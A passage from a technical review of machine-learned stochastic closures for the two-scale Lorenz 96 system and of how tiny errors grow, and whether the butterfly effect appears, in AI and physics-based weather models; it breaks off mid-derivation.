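The closure problem is to find a function U(Xₖ) that works in place of the sum. To obtain training values, researchers run the full system and apply the subtraction described earlier to slow states a short interval Δt apart:

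U = −Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + F − [Xₖ(t + Δt) − Xₖ(t)]/Δt.

Adding up the fast variables would also give the missing term, but this calculation imitates the usual situation in atmospheric modelling, where nobody has a direct record of that term. It gives the term's average effect over the interval rather than its effect at one instant.

Kühbacher and colleagues trained their closures on 3,000 time units of such a run. With one state every 0.005 units, that is 600,000 states, or 4.8 million pairs of Xₖ and U. A model with a good closure needs much less computation than the full system. Parthipan and colleagues count about 88,000 arithmetic operations per 0.005 time units for the full system and 334 for a model with a cubic closure.

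### Why one slow state has many fast effects

A change of units shows why no function of Xₖ can reproduce U exactly. Let y = bY and measure time in units of 1/c, so that t′ = ct. The equation for the fast variables then becomes

dyⱼ/dt′ = −yⱼ₊₁(yⱼ₊₂ − yⱼ₋₁) − yⱼ + hXₖ.

This is the one-scale Lorenz 96 equation with the order of the ring reversed and hXₖ in place of the forcing F. With h = 1 and c = 10, the fast variables attached to a slow variable Xₖ near 8 behave roughly like a Lorenz 96 system with F = 8 that runs ten times as fast. Such a system is chaotic under constant forcing, so the sum of the fast variables would keep fluctuating even if Xₖ stayed constant.

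The same comparison gives the approximate size of the fluctuations in U. At F = 8, each variable has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 3.6. With b = c = 10, U is a tenth of the sum of 32 such values, so its average is about 7.4. If the 32 values varied independently, the standard deviation of U would be 3.6 × √32/10, or about 2.0. These figures are rough because the slow variables differ from group to group and keep changing. Stronger forcing makes a Lorenz 96 ring more variable, so the fluctuations in U should also increase with Xₖ. Mansfield and Christensen (2026) saw this increase in their training data in *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models*.

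A deterministic closure fitted by least squares returns the average, 7.4, every time Xₖ is 8. In the real system, the value is 5 on one occasion and 9 on another, so the system drifts away from the forecast. The ensemble members all get 7.4, so the closure adds no spread between them. This is equivalent to setting Q to zero in the rule P(next) = G P Gᵀ + Q, which leaves differences in the initial states as the only source of spread.

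### Noise with memory

The obvious remedy is to add a random number to the average. Daniel Wilks did this in *Effects of Stochastic Parametrizations in the Lorenz '96 System* (2005), and Arnold and colleagues developed the approach further. Their closures consist of a polynomial in Xₖ plus a residual e that follows a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

e(t + Δt) = φ · e(t) + σ√(1 − φ²) · z,

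where z is a new standard normal random number at each step. The factor √(1 − φ²) keeps the standard deviation of e at σ whatever the value of φ. When φ = 0, every value is independent of the last. When φ is close to 1, the residual changes slowly, and meteorologists call it red noise.

Mansfield and Christensen estimated φ = 0.985 for steps of 0.005 time units, so the correlation falls by a factor of e in 0.33 time units. This memory makes a large difference to the spread. Over one time unit, 200 independent residuals mostly cancel, and their combined effect on Xₖ has a standard deviation of

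σ × 0.005 × √200 = 0.07σ,

leaving aside friction and the growth of errors. With φ = 0.985, the combined effect is 0.67σ, nearly ten times as large, although the residuals have the same size at every step. For σ = 2, the two values are 0.14 and 1.3. A closure can therefore match the scatter in the training data perfectly and still produce an ensemble with far too little spread, if it draws each residual independently.

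### Adversarial and recurrent networks

Neural networks can replace either the polynomial or the rule for the noise. In *Machine Learning for Stochastic Parameterization* (2020), David John Gagne and colleagues replaced the polynomial with a generative adversarial network that takes Xₖ and a random number and returns U. The random number still follows an AR(1) process.

Parthipan and colleagues also replaced the AR(1) process with a recurrent network. Their closure is g(Xₖ) + r, where g is a small network and r is the residual. A second network carries eight hidden numbers from step to step, updates them with the latest residual, and uses them to predict the next residual. The model then adds noise of fixed size to the prediction. The closure can learn patterns in time that a single number φ cannot describe.

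Parthipan and colleagues compared this recurrent network with the cubic AR(1) closure of Arnold and colleagues and with Gagne and colleagues' adversarial network. At F = 20, they started 40 forecasts from each of 745 states and ran them for 3.5 time units. The cubic closure and the recurrent network had the smallest errors. From 0.75 time units onwards, the recurrent network's spread matched its error better than the cubic closure's did. The adversarial network had the largest errors and the least spread relative to its errors. This result may understate the original design's performance, because they could not reproduce the performance that Gagne and colleagues had reported, a failure they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

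Most of the recurrent network's advantage came from the memory. When the researchers replaced g with the ordinary cubic, the closure performed almost as well at F = 20 and took half as much computation to run.

They also tested the closures at forcings of 28, 32, 35 and 40. At F = 28 the slow variables range from −24 to 29, compared with −12 to 19 in the validation data at F = 21.5. The cubic closure blew up at all four forcings because its cubic term dominates far outside the training range. The two networks remained stable and had similar errors. The recurrent network's spread again matched its error best, while the adversarial network remained underdispersive.

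A change in the forcing F is an easier test for a closure than for an emulator. F appears in the known part of the slow equation, so the new value enters the forecast model directly. The closure is still applied to unfamiliar slow states, but the law linking those states to the fast variables is unchanged because F does not appear in the fast equation. The recurrent network also had an advantage because it was trained on runs at F = 19, 20, 20.5 and 21, whereas the other two closures were trained only at F = 20.

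### Splitting the spread by its source

Kühbacher and colleagues made 400 forecasts for each of 300 initial states by pairing each of 20 perturbations with each of 20 realisations of the closure's noise.

They split the variance of the table into three parts. The initial-state part is the variance of the row averages, and the model part is the variance of the column averages. The interaction is whatever remains:

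total variance = initial-state part + model part + interaction.

Suppose there are only two perturbations and two realisations. The first perturbed state leads to forecasts of 1 and 3, and the second leads to 5 and 11. The row averages are 2 and 8, with a variance of 9. The column averages are 3 and 7, with a variance of 4. The total variance is 14, which leaves 1 for the interaction. The interaction arises because changing the random numbers raises the forecast by 2 from the first initial state and by 6 from the second.

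With a deterministic closure, the model part is exactly zero. When the noise was independent at each step, the initial perturbations usually dominated the early growth of the spread. With the cubic AR(1) closure, the model part dominated. This agrees with the rough figures above, since the perturbations' standard deviation of 0.25 lies between 0.14 for independent noise and 1.3 for noise with memory.

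As in the full system, the perturbations changed how soon the forecasts became independent of each other, but not the final size of the spread. The same was true of the noise. If the spread is too small at long lead times because the model's attractor is too small, adding more noise therefore cannot correct it.

The interaction became the largest part of the variance after one or two time units. Kühbacher and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear coupling between the perturbations and the noise. But in a chaotic system, the interaction must eventually dominate. Once the 400 forecasts are independent, the average of any 20 of them is close to the overall mean, so the row and column averages each account for about 5% of the variance, leaving 90% for the interaction. The interaction's early growth is more informative, and was fastest for closures whose noise had memory.

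### Flexible closures compared with a cubic

The most flexible closures in the study were normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible neural network that turns normally distributed random numbers into values of U, with the slow state as an input. Because the network is invertible, researchers can calculate the exact probability of each training value and maximize it. A flow can represent skewed or irregular scatter that changes with the state, whereas the AR(1) residual is normal and has the same spread in every state.

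Kühbacher and colleagues trained some versions of the flow on independent random numbers and afterwards fed them numbers from an AR(1) process. In another version, the "history flow", they included memory in the training by also giving the flow the slow variables from the previous step. The table gives errors and pattern correlations at five time units for ordinary ensembles of 20 members. A pattern correlation of 1 means that the highs and lows in the ensemble mean are in the right places. The last column summarizes how well spread matched error at one to three time units, mostly from the larger ensembles.

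| Closure | Error | Pattern correlation | Spread compared with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 5.30 | 0.19 | clearly too small |
| Bayesian cubic | 5.31 | 0.19 | clearly too small |
| Cubic with AR(1) noise | 4.89 | 0.28 | close, and the best at two and three units |
| Flow, independent noise | 4.78 | 0.36 | smaller than with AR(1) noise |
| Flow, AR(1) noise added after training | 4.77 | 0.36 | close at one unit, too small by three |
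| Flow trained with AR(1) noise | 4.82 | 0.34 | close |
| History flow, AR(1) noise | 4.82 | 0.36 | clearly too small |

The cubic closure's error of 5.30 is larger than the 5.07 a forecaster would get by always predicting the long-run mean. It is also larger than the error of about 5.20 expected from averaging 20 states picked at random from the attractor. At five time units, the members of the cubic ensemble were still too close together and often in the wrong place.

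Memory made the clearest difference to calibration. Adding memory to the flow brought the spread much closer to the error at short lead times, but hardly changed the error at five time units. Replacing the cubic with a flow reduced the error a little but did not improve calibration. All the closures became more underdispersive between one and two time units.

The flows' gain in accuracy may come from their extra inputs rather than their flexibility. They used all eight slow variables, while the cubic closures used only the one whose U they were predicting. Testing a cubic that included neighbouring variables would show how much of the gain comes from the extra inputs. In long runs, the flows' histograms of the slow variables were slightly further from the truth than the cubic closures' were. The true histogram is nearly normal, which makes it easy for the cubic closures to match.

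### Why the Bayesian cubic gave almost no early spread

With the Bayesian cubic, each realisation uses a different draw of the four coefficients. These draws produced almost no spread at first, and their contribution to the spread began to grow noticeably only at about three time units.

The reason is that there was so much training data that the plausible curves were almost identical. When a curve with p coefficients is fitted to n independent points with scatter σ, its typical uncertainty is σ√(p/n). For four coefficients and 4.8 million points, this is about a thousandth of σ. But the points are not independent, because successive residuals are so similar. With φ = 0.985, the 4.8 million points contain roughly as much information as 36,000 independent ones, which raises the uncertainty to about a hundredth of σ. The regression assumed independence and so understated the uncertainty about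 tenfold, but even the larger figure is tiny. If σ is 2, two draws of the coefficients change the rate of change by a few hundredths at most, while the actual value of U typically differs from the curve by about 2.

The late growth in the model part came from chaos, which amplifies small differences between the cubics as it does any small error. Wu and colleagues point out that a distribution over a closure's parameters cannot directly represent the effect of unresolved variables, so they recommend adding a random process to the equations.

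### A Bayesian network with both kinds of uncertainty

Mansfield and Christensen's Bayesian network has two hidden layers of 16 units. For each draw of the weights, it takes Xₖ and returns a mean and a variance for U. The average of these variances measures the aleatoric uncertainty, which is the scatter in U due to the fast variables. The variance of the means across draws measures the epistemic uncertainty about the weights.

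Mansfield and Christensen trained the network on only 800 pairs of values, so its weights remained much less certain than Kühbacher and colleagues' four coefficients. The epistemic part of the variance was still small, except near the edges of the data. Larger training sets did not reduce it much, although more data should remove this kind of uncertainty. Part of it probably came from approximating the distribution of the weights by a multivariate normal distribution. When they sampled the weights by a more exact method, the total variance was similar but the epistemic part was smaller.

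The short forecasts used 50 members from each of 100 initial states and tested aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately and together. With independent noise at every step, the spread was always smaller than the error. In one example, the members left the true path after about 0.4 time units but separated from each other only after 0.6. With AR(1) noise, spread and error grew at nearly the same rate whenever aleatoric uncertainty was included, and the errors also grew more slowly. Adding epistemic uncertainty made almost no difference, and on its own it gave too little spread. A version of the network with the same variance in every state gave slightly too much spread with AR(1) noise, so letting the variance depend on Xₖ helped.

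The epistemic part mattered in runs of 1,000 time units, which Mansfield and Christensen equate with 14 years. They measured the share of time the system spends in the regime with a single wave around the ring, which is 38% at F = 20. In ensembles with only aleatoric noise, this share varied little between members and was too low in most of them. Noise that lasts for 0.33 time units averages out over such a run. If its standard deviation is 2, its mean over the run typically differs from zero by only 0.05. An error in the weights does not average out if each member keeps the same weights throughout the run.

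Mansfield and Christensen therefore drew one set of weights per member and held it fixed. This ensemble was wide enough to include the true share, but some members stayed in one regime unrealistically long. Adding AR(1) noise helped them switch regimes. When F changed to 16 or 24, the closure reproduced the direction of the shift between regimes. The ensemble with noise alone was again too confident, especially at F = 16, where it missed the true share, while the ensembles with different weights included it.

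They then discarded members whose share was more than one standard deviation from the truth after 200 time units at F = 20. Six members remained in the ensemble with fixed weights alone, and ten in the ensemble that also had noise. At 1,000 time units the remaining members were centred on the truth and much closer together. The selection also improved most of the results at the other two forcings, although it used no data from them, but it barely improved the combined ensemble at F = 24.

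### Closures that use past states

Past slow states can explain some of the scatter in U. Researchers calculate the training target from two successive slow states, so you can recover the last value of U almost exactly from such a pair. With φ = 0.985, that value would leave only √(1 − 0.985²), or 17%, of the scatter unexplained at the next step. A closure that uses past states could therefore generate its own memory. But Kühbacher and colleagues' history flows were among the most underdispersive closures in their study, and it is not clear why.

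Bhouri and Gentine had more success with a Bayesian network that uses the current value of a slow variable and its values 0.02 and 0.04 time units earlier. They trained it on 100 time units of the slow variables at F = 15, with 3% noise. They ran the forecast model for several steps and adjusted the weights until it matched the data, without calculating U first. They then drew sets of weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the probability to search the large space of possible weights efficiently.

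In forecasts of ten time units, 13% to 14% of the true values lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. For a calibrated normal forecast, about 5% would, so the spread was still too small. A network that used only the current value did much worse, with 67% to 74% of the true values outside that range. Its weights were uncertain too, but no choice of weights could supply the missing information.

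This evidence comes from only two forecasts, one started from the first training state and one from the last. The system also appears far more predictable than the one at F = 20. Bhouri and Gentine give a Lyapunov exponent of 14.8 for the slow variables, but at that rate a 3% error would grow to full size in about a quarter of a time unit. Their history-based forecasts were still accurate after ten time units, so errors in the slow variables must have grown much more slowly. The closure has no random term, so all the spread comes from uncertainty in its weights. This worked better than it did in the Bayesian cubic because the network had tens of thousands of weights and fewer than 10,000 training states.

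Bhouri and Gentine also report that the numerical solution of the full equations broke down with a time step of 0.02, while the model with the learned closure stayed stable. They conclude that the network corrects errors from the long time step. However, the full system needs short steps mainly because of its fast variables, so removing those variables would help stability whatever the closure had learned.

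### Learning the term from long-run statistics

Wu and colleagues' alternative to calculating U from successive states is to fit the closure to long-run statistics of the slow variables. Their method, ensemble Kalman inversion, treats the closure's parameters as the unknown state and the statistics as observations. The researchers run the model with many different sets of parameters and calculate the statistics of each run. For one parameter θ and one statistic G, each set then changes by

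K × (observed statistic − simulated statistic), with K = cov(θ, G)/(var(G) + R),

where the covariance and variance are taken across the runs and R is the error variance of the observed statistic. If runs with a larger θ tend to have a larger G, and the simulated G is too small, the update increases θ.

Wu and colleagues used 36 slow variables with ten fast ones each. With c = 10, a simple closure with four unknown coefficients reproduced the long-run distribution of the slow variables. The closure was fitted to only 44 statistics, the means and second moments of eight slow variables. A network trained directly on 36,000 pairs of Xₖ and U did equally well.

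They then reduced c to 3, which brings the two timescales closer together, and increased h to keep the coupling equally strong. A deterministic function of Xₖ now failed with either kind of data. It matched the statistics well when fitted to 154 of them, but had the wrong long-run distribution. Including neighbouring variables or adding random noise improved the distribution. Noise whose size depended on Xₖ gave the best agreement.

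The successful fits had different sets of parameters that matched the statistics about equally well but gave visibly different long-run distributions. Wu and colleagues suspect that the statistics contain too little information, and counting them supports this. The 154 statistics are the first four moments of each of the 36 variables, plus ten values of the autocorrelation, which measures how similar a variable is to its own past. All 36 variables have the same long-run behaviour, so apart from sampling error there are only four distinct moments. That leaves 14 distinct numbers to determine a closure with 19 parameters when the noise has a constant size, or 36 parameters when it depends on the state.

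Different closures can also share exactly the same long-run distribution. A simple example is a variable that returns to zero at rate a while independent noise of strength s disturbs it:

dX = −aX dt + s dW,

where dW is the random increment. Its long-run distribution is normal with variance s²/(2a), so a = 1 with s² = 2 and a = 4 with s² = 8 both give a variance of 1. Starting from an exactly known state, however, the forecast variance after a time t is (1 − e^(−2at)) times the long-run variance. After 0.25 time units, the standard deviation is 0.63 in the first case and 0.93 in the second. A researcher who matched only the histogram could not tell which spread was right. The autocorrelation at the same lag distinguishes them, since it is 0.78 for a = 1 and 0.37 for a = 4. This is a good reason to include autocorrelations among the statistics, as Wu and colleagues did for c = 3.

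Data also provide no information about states the system never visits. In another test, Wu and colleagues removed a term from a model of human glucose and insulin and trained a network to replace it. The network was accurate for insulin values up to 110, the range that occurred in the true solution, but inaccurate above 110.

Extra constraints can rule out some wrong answers. Wu and colleagues penalized parameters that have little effect on the statistics, to keep unnecessary terms out of the closure. They also tested a physical constraint on the one-scale system by removing its product terms and training a network to replace them. Training on 36,000 exact values gave the wrong long-run distribution, and further training on statistics hardly helped. The distribution was correct when they also required the learned term to conserve energy at every moment, as the true product terms do. They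 judged all these Lorenz closures by long-run statistics and did not test the spread of forecasts from known starting states.

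## Error growth across scales in Lorenz systems and AI weather models

A model can represent errors of ordinary size well and still misrepresent much smaller ones. This hardly affects tomorrow's forecast, but it changes estimates of how far ahead forecasts could reach if observations kept improving.

### Chaos and the butterfly effect

In Lorenz 63, every tenfold reduction in the initial error extends a forecast by the same 2.5 time units, so sufficiently accurate observations would allow a forecast of any length. People often call this sensitivity to initial error the butterfly effect, but Palmer and others reserve the name for a stronger property. When a flow contains many scales of motion, smaller errors can grow faster, so each improvement in the observations extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the forecast length may have a finite limit.

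Lorenz made this argument in 1969, in *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion*. A simplified version starts with an error in the smallest eddies only. It ruins the forecast of those eddies, then of eddies twice as large, and so on up to the largest weather systems. Each stage takes roughly as long as an eddy needs to turn over, which is its size L divided by its wind speed. In the standard theory of turbulence, the wind speed is proportional to L^(1/3), so

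turnover time ∝ L/L^(1/3) = L^(2/3).

Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the largest scale takes a time T, all the stages together take

T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T.

The sum is finite even though the number of stages is not. Observations that cover the five largest scales already give 2.4T, or 90% of the limit. Covering five more scales requires detail 32 times finer and adds only 0.24T. If T were five days, no observing network could extend the forecast beyond about 13.5 days. Lorenz's own calculation used a simplified model of turbulence. It put the limit for the largest scales at about two weeks, according to Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

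The argument depends on how the flow's energy is distributed across scales. The L^(1/3) law corresponds to kinetic energy that falls with wavenumber k (the number of waves around the globe) as k^(−5/3). In larger weather systems the energy falls more steeply, as k^(−3). Wind speed is then proportional to L, so every eddy takes equally long to turn over and the sum has no limit. Selz and Craig place the change between the two laws at about 400 km. In this simple picture, errors in large weather systems grow as in ordinary chaos, and only errors confined to smaller scales grow faster.

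### What the Lorenz systems can show

Lorenz 63 has no separate scales. While an error is small enough for its squares and products to be negligible, its growth rate does not depend on its size, so halving the initial error halves the error at every later time. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* with ensembles from 10,000 starting states. A neural network trained on Lorenz 63 closely reproduced the growth at every initial error size.

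The one-scale Lorenz 96 system has variables at many positions but only one timescale, because every variable obeys the same equation and there are no smaller-scale variables between them. Lorenz and Emanuel's error of 0.0001 took about as long to grow as expected from exponential growth, whereas a butterfly effect would have made it grow faster.

The two-scale system contains, in effect, two terms of Lorenz's series. An error in the fast variables grows quickly until it saturates. By then it has disturbed the slow variables, where it continues to grow more slowly. For the usual settings of F = 20 and c = 10, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that very small errors in the slow variables grow at a rate of 21.9 per time unit. At that rate, the perturbations of 0.25 that Kühbacher and colleagues used would have saturated in about 0.15 time units, but they took three or four. This difference between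 the growth rates of very small and larger errors probably also explains the surprisingly high Lyapunov exponent that Bhouri and Gentine reported.

Even the two-scale system has no true predictability limit. Its fast variables set the shortest timescale, so all errors below a certain size grow at the same rate. Below that size, each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by ln(10)/21.9, or 0.105 time units, which is about half a day at five days per time unit. This gain is small but stays constant as the error is reduced further, so the system imitates the butterfly effect only over a limited range of error sizes.

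### Difference kinetic energy

To measure error growth in a weather model, researchers start an ensemble from slightly different states and calculate how much the winds of its members differ. The usual measure is difference kinetic energy (DKE):

DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the east–west and north–south winds, and the variances are taken across the ensemble at each point and then averaged over the globe. Hassanzadeh and colleagues include a factor of ½, which makes no difference to growth rates. For Lorenz 96, they use half the sum of the ensemble variances of the eight slow variables.

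Difference kinetic energy (DKE) is a squared quantity, so perturbations a thousand times smaller start with a millionth of the DKE. On a logarithmic graph of DKE over time, ordinary chaos gives parallel lines for different starting amplitudes. With the butterfly effect, the lower lines rise more steeply and begin to move closer to the others.

### Tiny errors in AI weather models

In a 2023 pilot study, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny perturbations grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. If the model were right, better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. Their 2026 study added five other AI models: Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM, a hybrid, solves equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for unresolved processes. They compared the AI models with ICON, a physics-based model, at grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 km.

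Every ensemble had five members and started on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorm activity over North America. Selz and Craig reduced ECMWF's estimates of the analysis error to 0.1% of their size. In ICON at 2.5 km, DKE then increased about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold. After two days the growth slowed to a doubling time of about a day.

To look for a predictability limit, they also ran 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of initial perturbation, from 100% down to 0.1%, and recorded when DKE reached a quarter of its saturation level. ICON at 2.5 km needed too much computation for this test, so they used its coarser versions as the reference.

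| Model and processor | Faster growth of tiny errors | Implied predictability limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON, 20 to 80 km | yes | 12 to 13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora on GPU; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPU | no | none |
| GraphCast on GPU | yes, from numerical noise | about 15 days |
| GraphCast on CPU; NeuralGCM on GPU | yes, from numerical noise | about 17 days |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on GPU | weak, from numerical noise | unclear |

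Graphics processors (GPUs) often calculate with reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the perturbations under study. Tests on an ordinary processor (CPU) revealed this noise. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost all their fast growth, and GraphCast's DKE fell by a factor of about five. GenCast could not run on a CPU, but its errors had the same suspicious pattern. They were spread evenly over the map, whereas ICON's errors gathered where rain was falling. At small scales, GenCast's errors also stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level at which real weather differences saturate.

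In the AI models without noise, the errors after 12 hours already resembled the pattern in ECMWF's operational ensemble, with correlations above 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for ICON. These AI models skipped the stage in which errors grow inside storms and spread outwards. Winds flowing out of storms accounted for most of the early error growth in ICON, but only 30% to 40% in these AI models.

All this evidence comes from one start date, and the reference is itself a simulation, because nobody can rerun the atmosphere with one small change. ICON's versions differed in their details but all showed the same qualitative features of error growth, so those features are unlikely to be caused by the choice of resolution.

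### Four probabilistic models

A model that generates its own ensemble might do better than a deterministic model with perturbed inputs. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (September 2026) compared GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and a probabilistic version of NeuralGCM with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. They used 50 members and calculated DKE separately for each scale. The start date was again 26 June 2021, so they tested the new models on the same weather as before.

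At scales of 4,000 km and more, the AI ensembles behaved realistically. Three began with less spread than ECMWF's ensemble and caught up within about 12 hours, while GenCast started at a similar level. At 400 km, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble was saturated from the start and stayed constant. The spread of AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast also stayed constant. NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the DKE at this scale and should have caught up quickly, but it did not. The researchers suggest two possible reasons: this scale is close to the limit of the model's grid, and one part of its training score left out scales this small.

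Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models poorly reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors. At 400 km, however, only NeuralGCM's errors could still grow this way, because those of the other three models were already saturated. The ensemble members also differed because the models used their own random numbers, which produce uncertainties of ordinary size. Selz and Craig explain that such an ensemble tests operational spread but cannot test the butterfly effect, which requires tiny, known initial differences.

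Over four and a half days, forecasts from ECMWF's model lost kinetic energy at small scales, as did those from NeuralGCM to a lesser extent. Forecasts from GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained small-scale energy, possibly because the models' random inputs have no spatial correlation. A forecast can therefore have a realistic amount of small-scale energy at a given moment and still move energy between scales incorrectly.

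### Twelve networks on Lorenz 96

Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system to test whether the training data cause the missing growth. Three of their forecasting networks received and predicted only the eight slow variables, and three received and predicted all 264 variables. The three networks in each set had time steps of 0.005, 0.025 and 0.05 time units, one each. Another six networks used the same combinations of variables and time steps but predicted the previous state instead of the next one.

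All 12 networks had seven hidden layers of 1,024 units and were trained to minimize the squared error of a single step. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each network. The training data covered 45,000 time units, or about 600 years at five days per time unit. The tests used 100 starting states from a separate run.

The networks with only slow variables resembled AI weather models. With the longest step, tiny errors grew at the same rate whatever their size, 2.8 per time unit, which is about an eighth of the true rate. A tenfold cut in the initial error would then extend the forecast range by 0.8 time units, or four days, instead of half a day. The network with all the variables and the shortest step had a growth rate of 26.8, within the variation between starting states in the true system. Its smallest errors grew fastest, although they grew too fast at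 first. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

The proposed explanation is that coarse data omit the fast variables, through which errors grow quickly. A network trained on such data learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones, much as a deterministic closure does, but not how a tiny difference in a fast variable becomes a large difference in a slow one. Its own small errors therefore grow slowly, and the forecast stays accurate for longer.

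This cannot fully explain the sevenfold difference in accuracy. The complete data include everything in the coarse data, so a perfectly trained network could ignore the fast variables and forecast at least as well. The networks with complete data were poorly fitted. With the shortest step, their typical error in the slow variables after one step was 0.038, compared with 0.0056 for the network with slow variables only, so the gap was almost sevenfold before errors had time to grow.

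The harder task is a likely cause of the poor fit, because a network of the same size had to predict 264 values, of which only eight counted in the score. The poor fit and fast error growth then both added to the forecast error. Adding random errors of about 0.038 per step to the network with only slow variables would show how much the poor fit adds on its own.

The growth of tiny errors depended much less on the time step than on the missing variables. Networks with only slow variables had nearly the same growth rate at the shortest step (3.05) as at the longest (2.8), and showed no butterfly effect at either.

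Slow error growth may help explain why AI weather models succeed with only 40 years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 1994 estimate that forecasters would need about 10³⁰ years of records to find a past state close enough to today's. That estimate assumed that the weather had to match over a large area. A network can also combine local patterns from different places and dates, as Bocquet and colleagues' network appeared to do on the Lorenz 96 ring.

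### Predicting the past

The other six networks predicted earlier states from the present one, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues call backcasting. This is practically impossible with the exact equations because errors that shrink when time runs forwards grow when it runs backwards. In Lorenz 63, the fastest backward growth rate is 14.57, 16 times the forward rate, and this growth drives the solution off the attractor. The two-scale Lorenz 96 equations blew up within a fraction of a time unit when the researchers ran them in reverse.

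Networks trained on coarse data could nevertheless predict the past. On ERA5, a forecasting network was skilful for 9.1 days and a backcasting network of the same design for 6.5 days. Predictions counted as skilful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average of the 500 hPa height field stayed above 0.6. Networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, could also predict the past, though the gap between forecasting and backcasting was larger. On Lorenz 96, backcasting worked with slow variables only and failed with complete data.

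A one-variable equation shows how this is possible. If X decays toward zero at rate a without noise, its value a time t earlier was e^(at) · X, so any error in X grows by the same factor when the equation is run backward. With independent random noise added, as in dX = −aX dt + s dW from the discussion of closures, the correlation between two values a time t apart in a long record is e^(−at), whichever comes first. The best estimate of the value a time t earlier is therefore e^(−at) · X, the same as the best estimate of the value a time t later, and the two estimates are equally accurate.

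Scales missing from the training data act partly like this noise. To make a backcast, the network estimates which earlier state on the attractor best fits the present one. It does not reverse friction and mixing, so it does not violate the second law of thermodynamics. Forecasts are still more accurate than backcasts because some irreversible processes are visible even in coarse data. On ERA5, the gap was widest in the tropics, where these processes are strongest.

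### From Lorenz 96 to Pangu-Weather

The developers of Pangu-Weather published four versions, trained on ERA5 with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts normally use the 24-hour version for most steps and the others for the remaining hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version separately, repeatedly feeding its output back in as input, from one starting date in each month of 2020 and 2021. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly at a rate that did not depend on their size, and forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, tiny errors grew almost as fast as in ICON, and forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. The researchers avoided reduced precision and checked that identical starting states produced identical forecasts, so the processor noise that Selz and Craig had found does not explain the growth.

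This result only loosely parallels the one on Lorenz 96. In both, more detailed data brought faster error growth and worse forecasts, but the two experiments changed different things. On Lorenz 96, a shorter time step had little effect on error growth unless the network also received the fast variables. The Pangu-Weather versions all use the same variables on the same grid and differ only in their time step. If the Lorenz result carried over directly, the 1-hour version would still lack fast error growth. However, ERA5 contains some fairly small scales, so it is not an exact counterpart of the slow variables alone.

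The loss of skill may also come simply from taking more steps, since every step adds an error. A ten-day forecast takes ten steps in the 24-hour version and 240 in the 1-hour version. Selz and Craig note that Pangu-Weather's accuracy falls as the step gets shorter, which is why its developers use the short-step versions only to fill gaps.

Some of the 1-hour version's error growth looks physical, because it began at small scales and moved to larger ones, as Lorenz's argument requires. But the spread at the smallest scales rose above the physical maximum, and the early growth was not necessarily strongest where it was raining. The forecasts could also become unrealistic near the poles, so the researchers left out latitudes beyond 60° when they compared the growth of DKE. For these reasons, Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim to have found the real butterfly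 effect.

Whether the training data included the smallest scales mattered most on Lorenz 96, but the researchers could not change this in weather data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km that represents clouds and storms by closures, so the smallest scales are already missing and cannot be restored. The researchers also judged that removing more scales would not be informative. High-resolution global simulations would allow a closer copy of the Lorenz experiment, with networks trained on the same simulated weather at several resolutions.

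A model that lacks small scales can still show the butterfly effect, depending on how it represents those scales. ICON with an 80 km grid was about as smooth as most of the AI models that Selz and Craig tested, yet tiny errors still grew quickly in it. ICON recalculates the effect of storms from the current state every few minutes, so a tiny difference can alter that effect almost at once. A network that learns the average change over 6 or 24 hours has no such mechanism.

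### Competing explanations

Selz and Craig explain the missing growth differently. They point out that AI weather models learn from analyses, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in their test. Two nearly identical analyses can therefore come from very different true states. A network trained on squared or absolute error learns a typical outcome for such cases, close to their average, so it should give nearly the same forecast for nearly the same input.

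Errors in the analyses cannot be a necessary cause, because the effect was also missing with the PlaSim and Lorenz 96 data, which came directly from simulations without data assimilation. Averaging is not a sufficient cause, because the Lorenz 96 networks with complete data also minimized squared error and still amplified tiny errors quickly.

These results do not rule out the averaging loss as a contributing cause, though. A network trained with squared error averages over whatever its inputs leave undetermined. In Lorenz 96 with slow variables only, that is the state of the fast variables. In ERA5, it includes the unresolved scales and the errors in the analysis. With complete and exact data, each input has only one outcome, so there is nothing to average. Coarse data and an averaging loss may therefore be two parts of the same cause.

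The best evidence against this view comes from diffusion models such as GenCast, which produce sharp forecasts but still lack the effect. However, both research groups gave every ensemble member the same random numbers, so only the initial perturbations could cause spread. In a diffusion model, the random numbers represent whatever the input does not determine, including the unresolved scales, so fixing them removes the part of the model most likely to limit predictability.

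If the random numbers vary, a model can have a predictability limit without any butterfly effect. Suppose errors double every day, and the model adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 each day. From a perfect initial state, the variance after n days is

0.01 × (4ⁿ − 1)/3,

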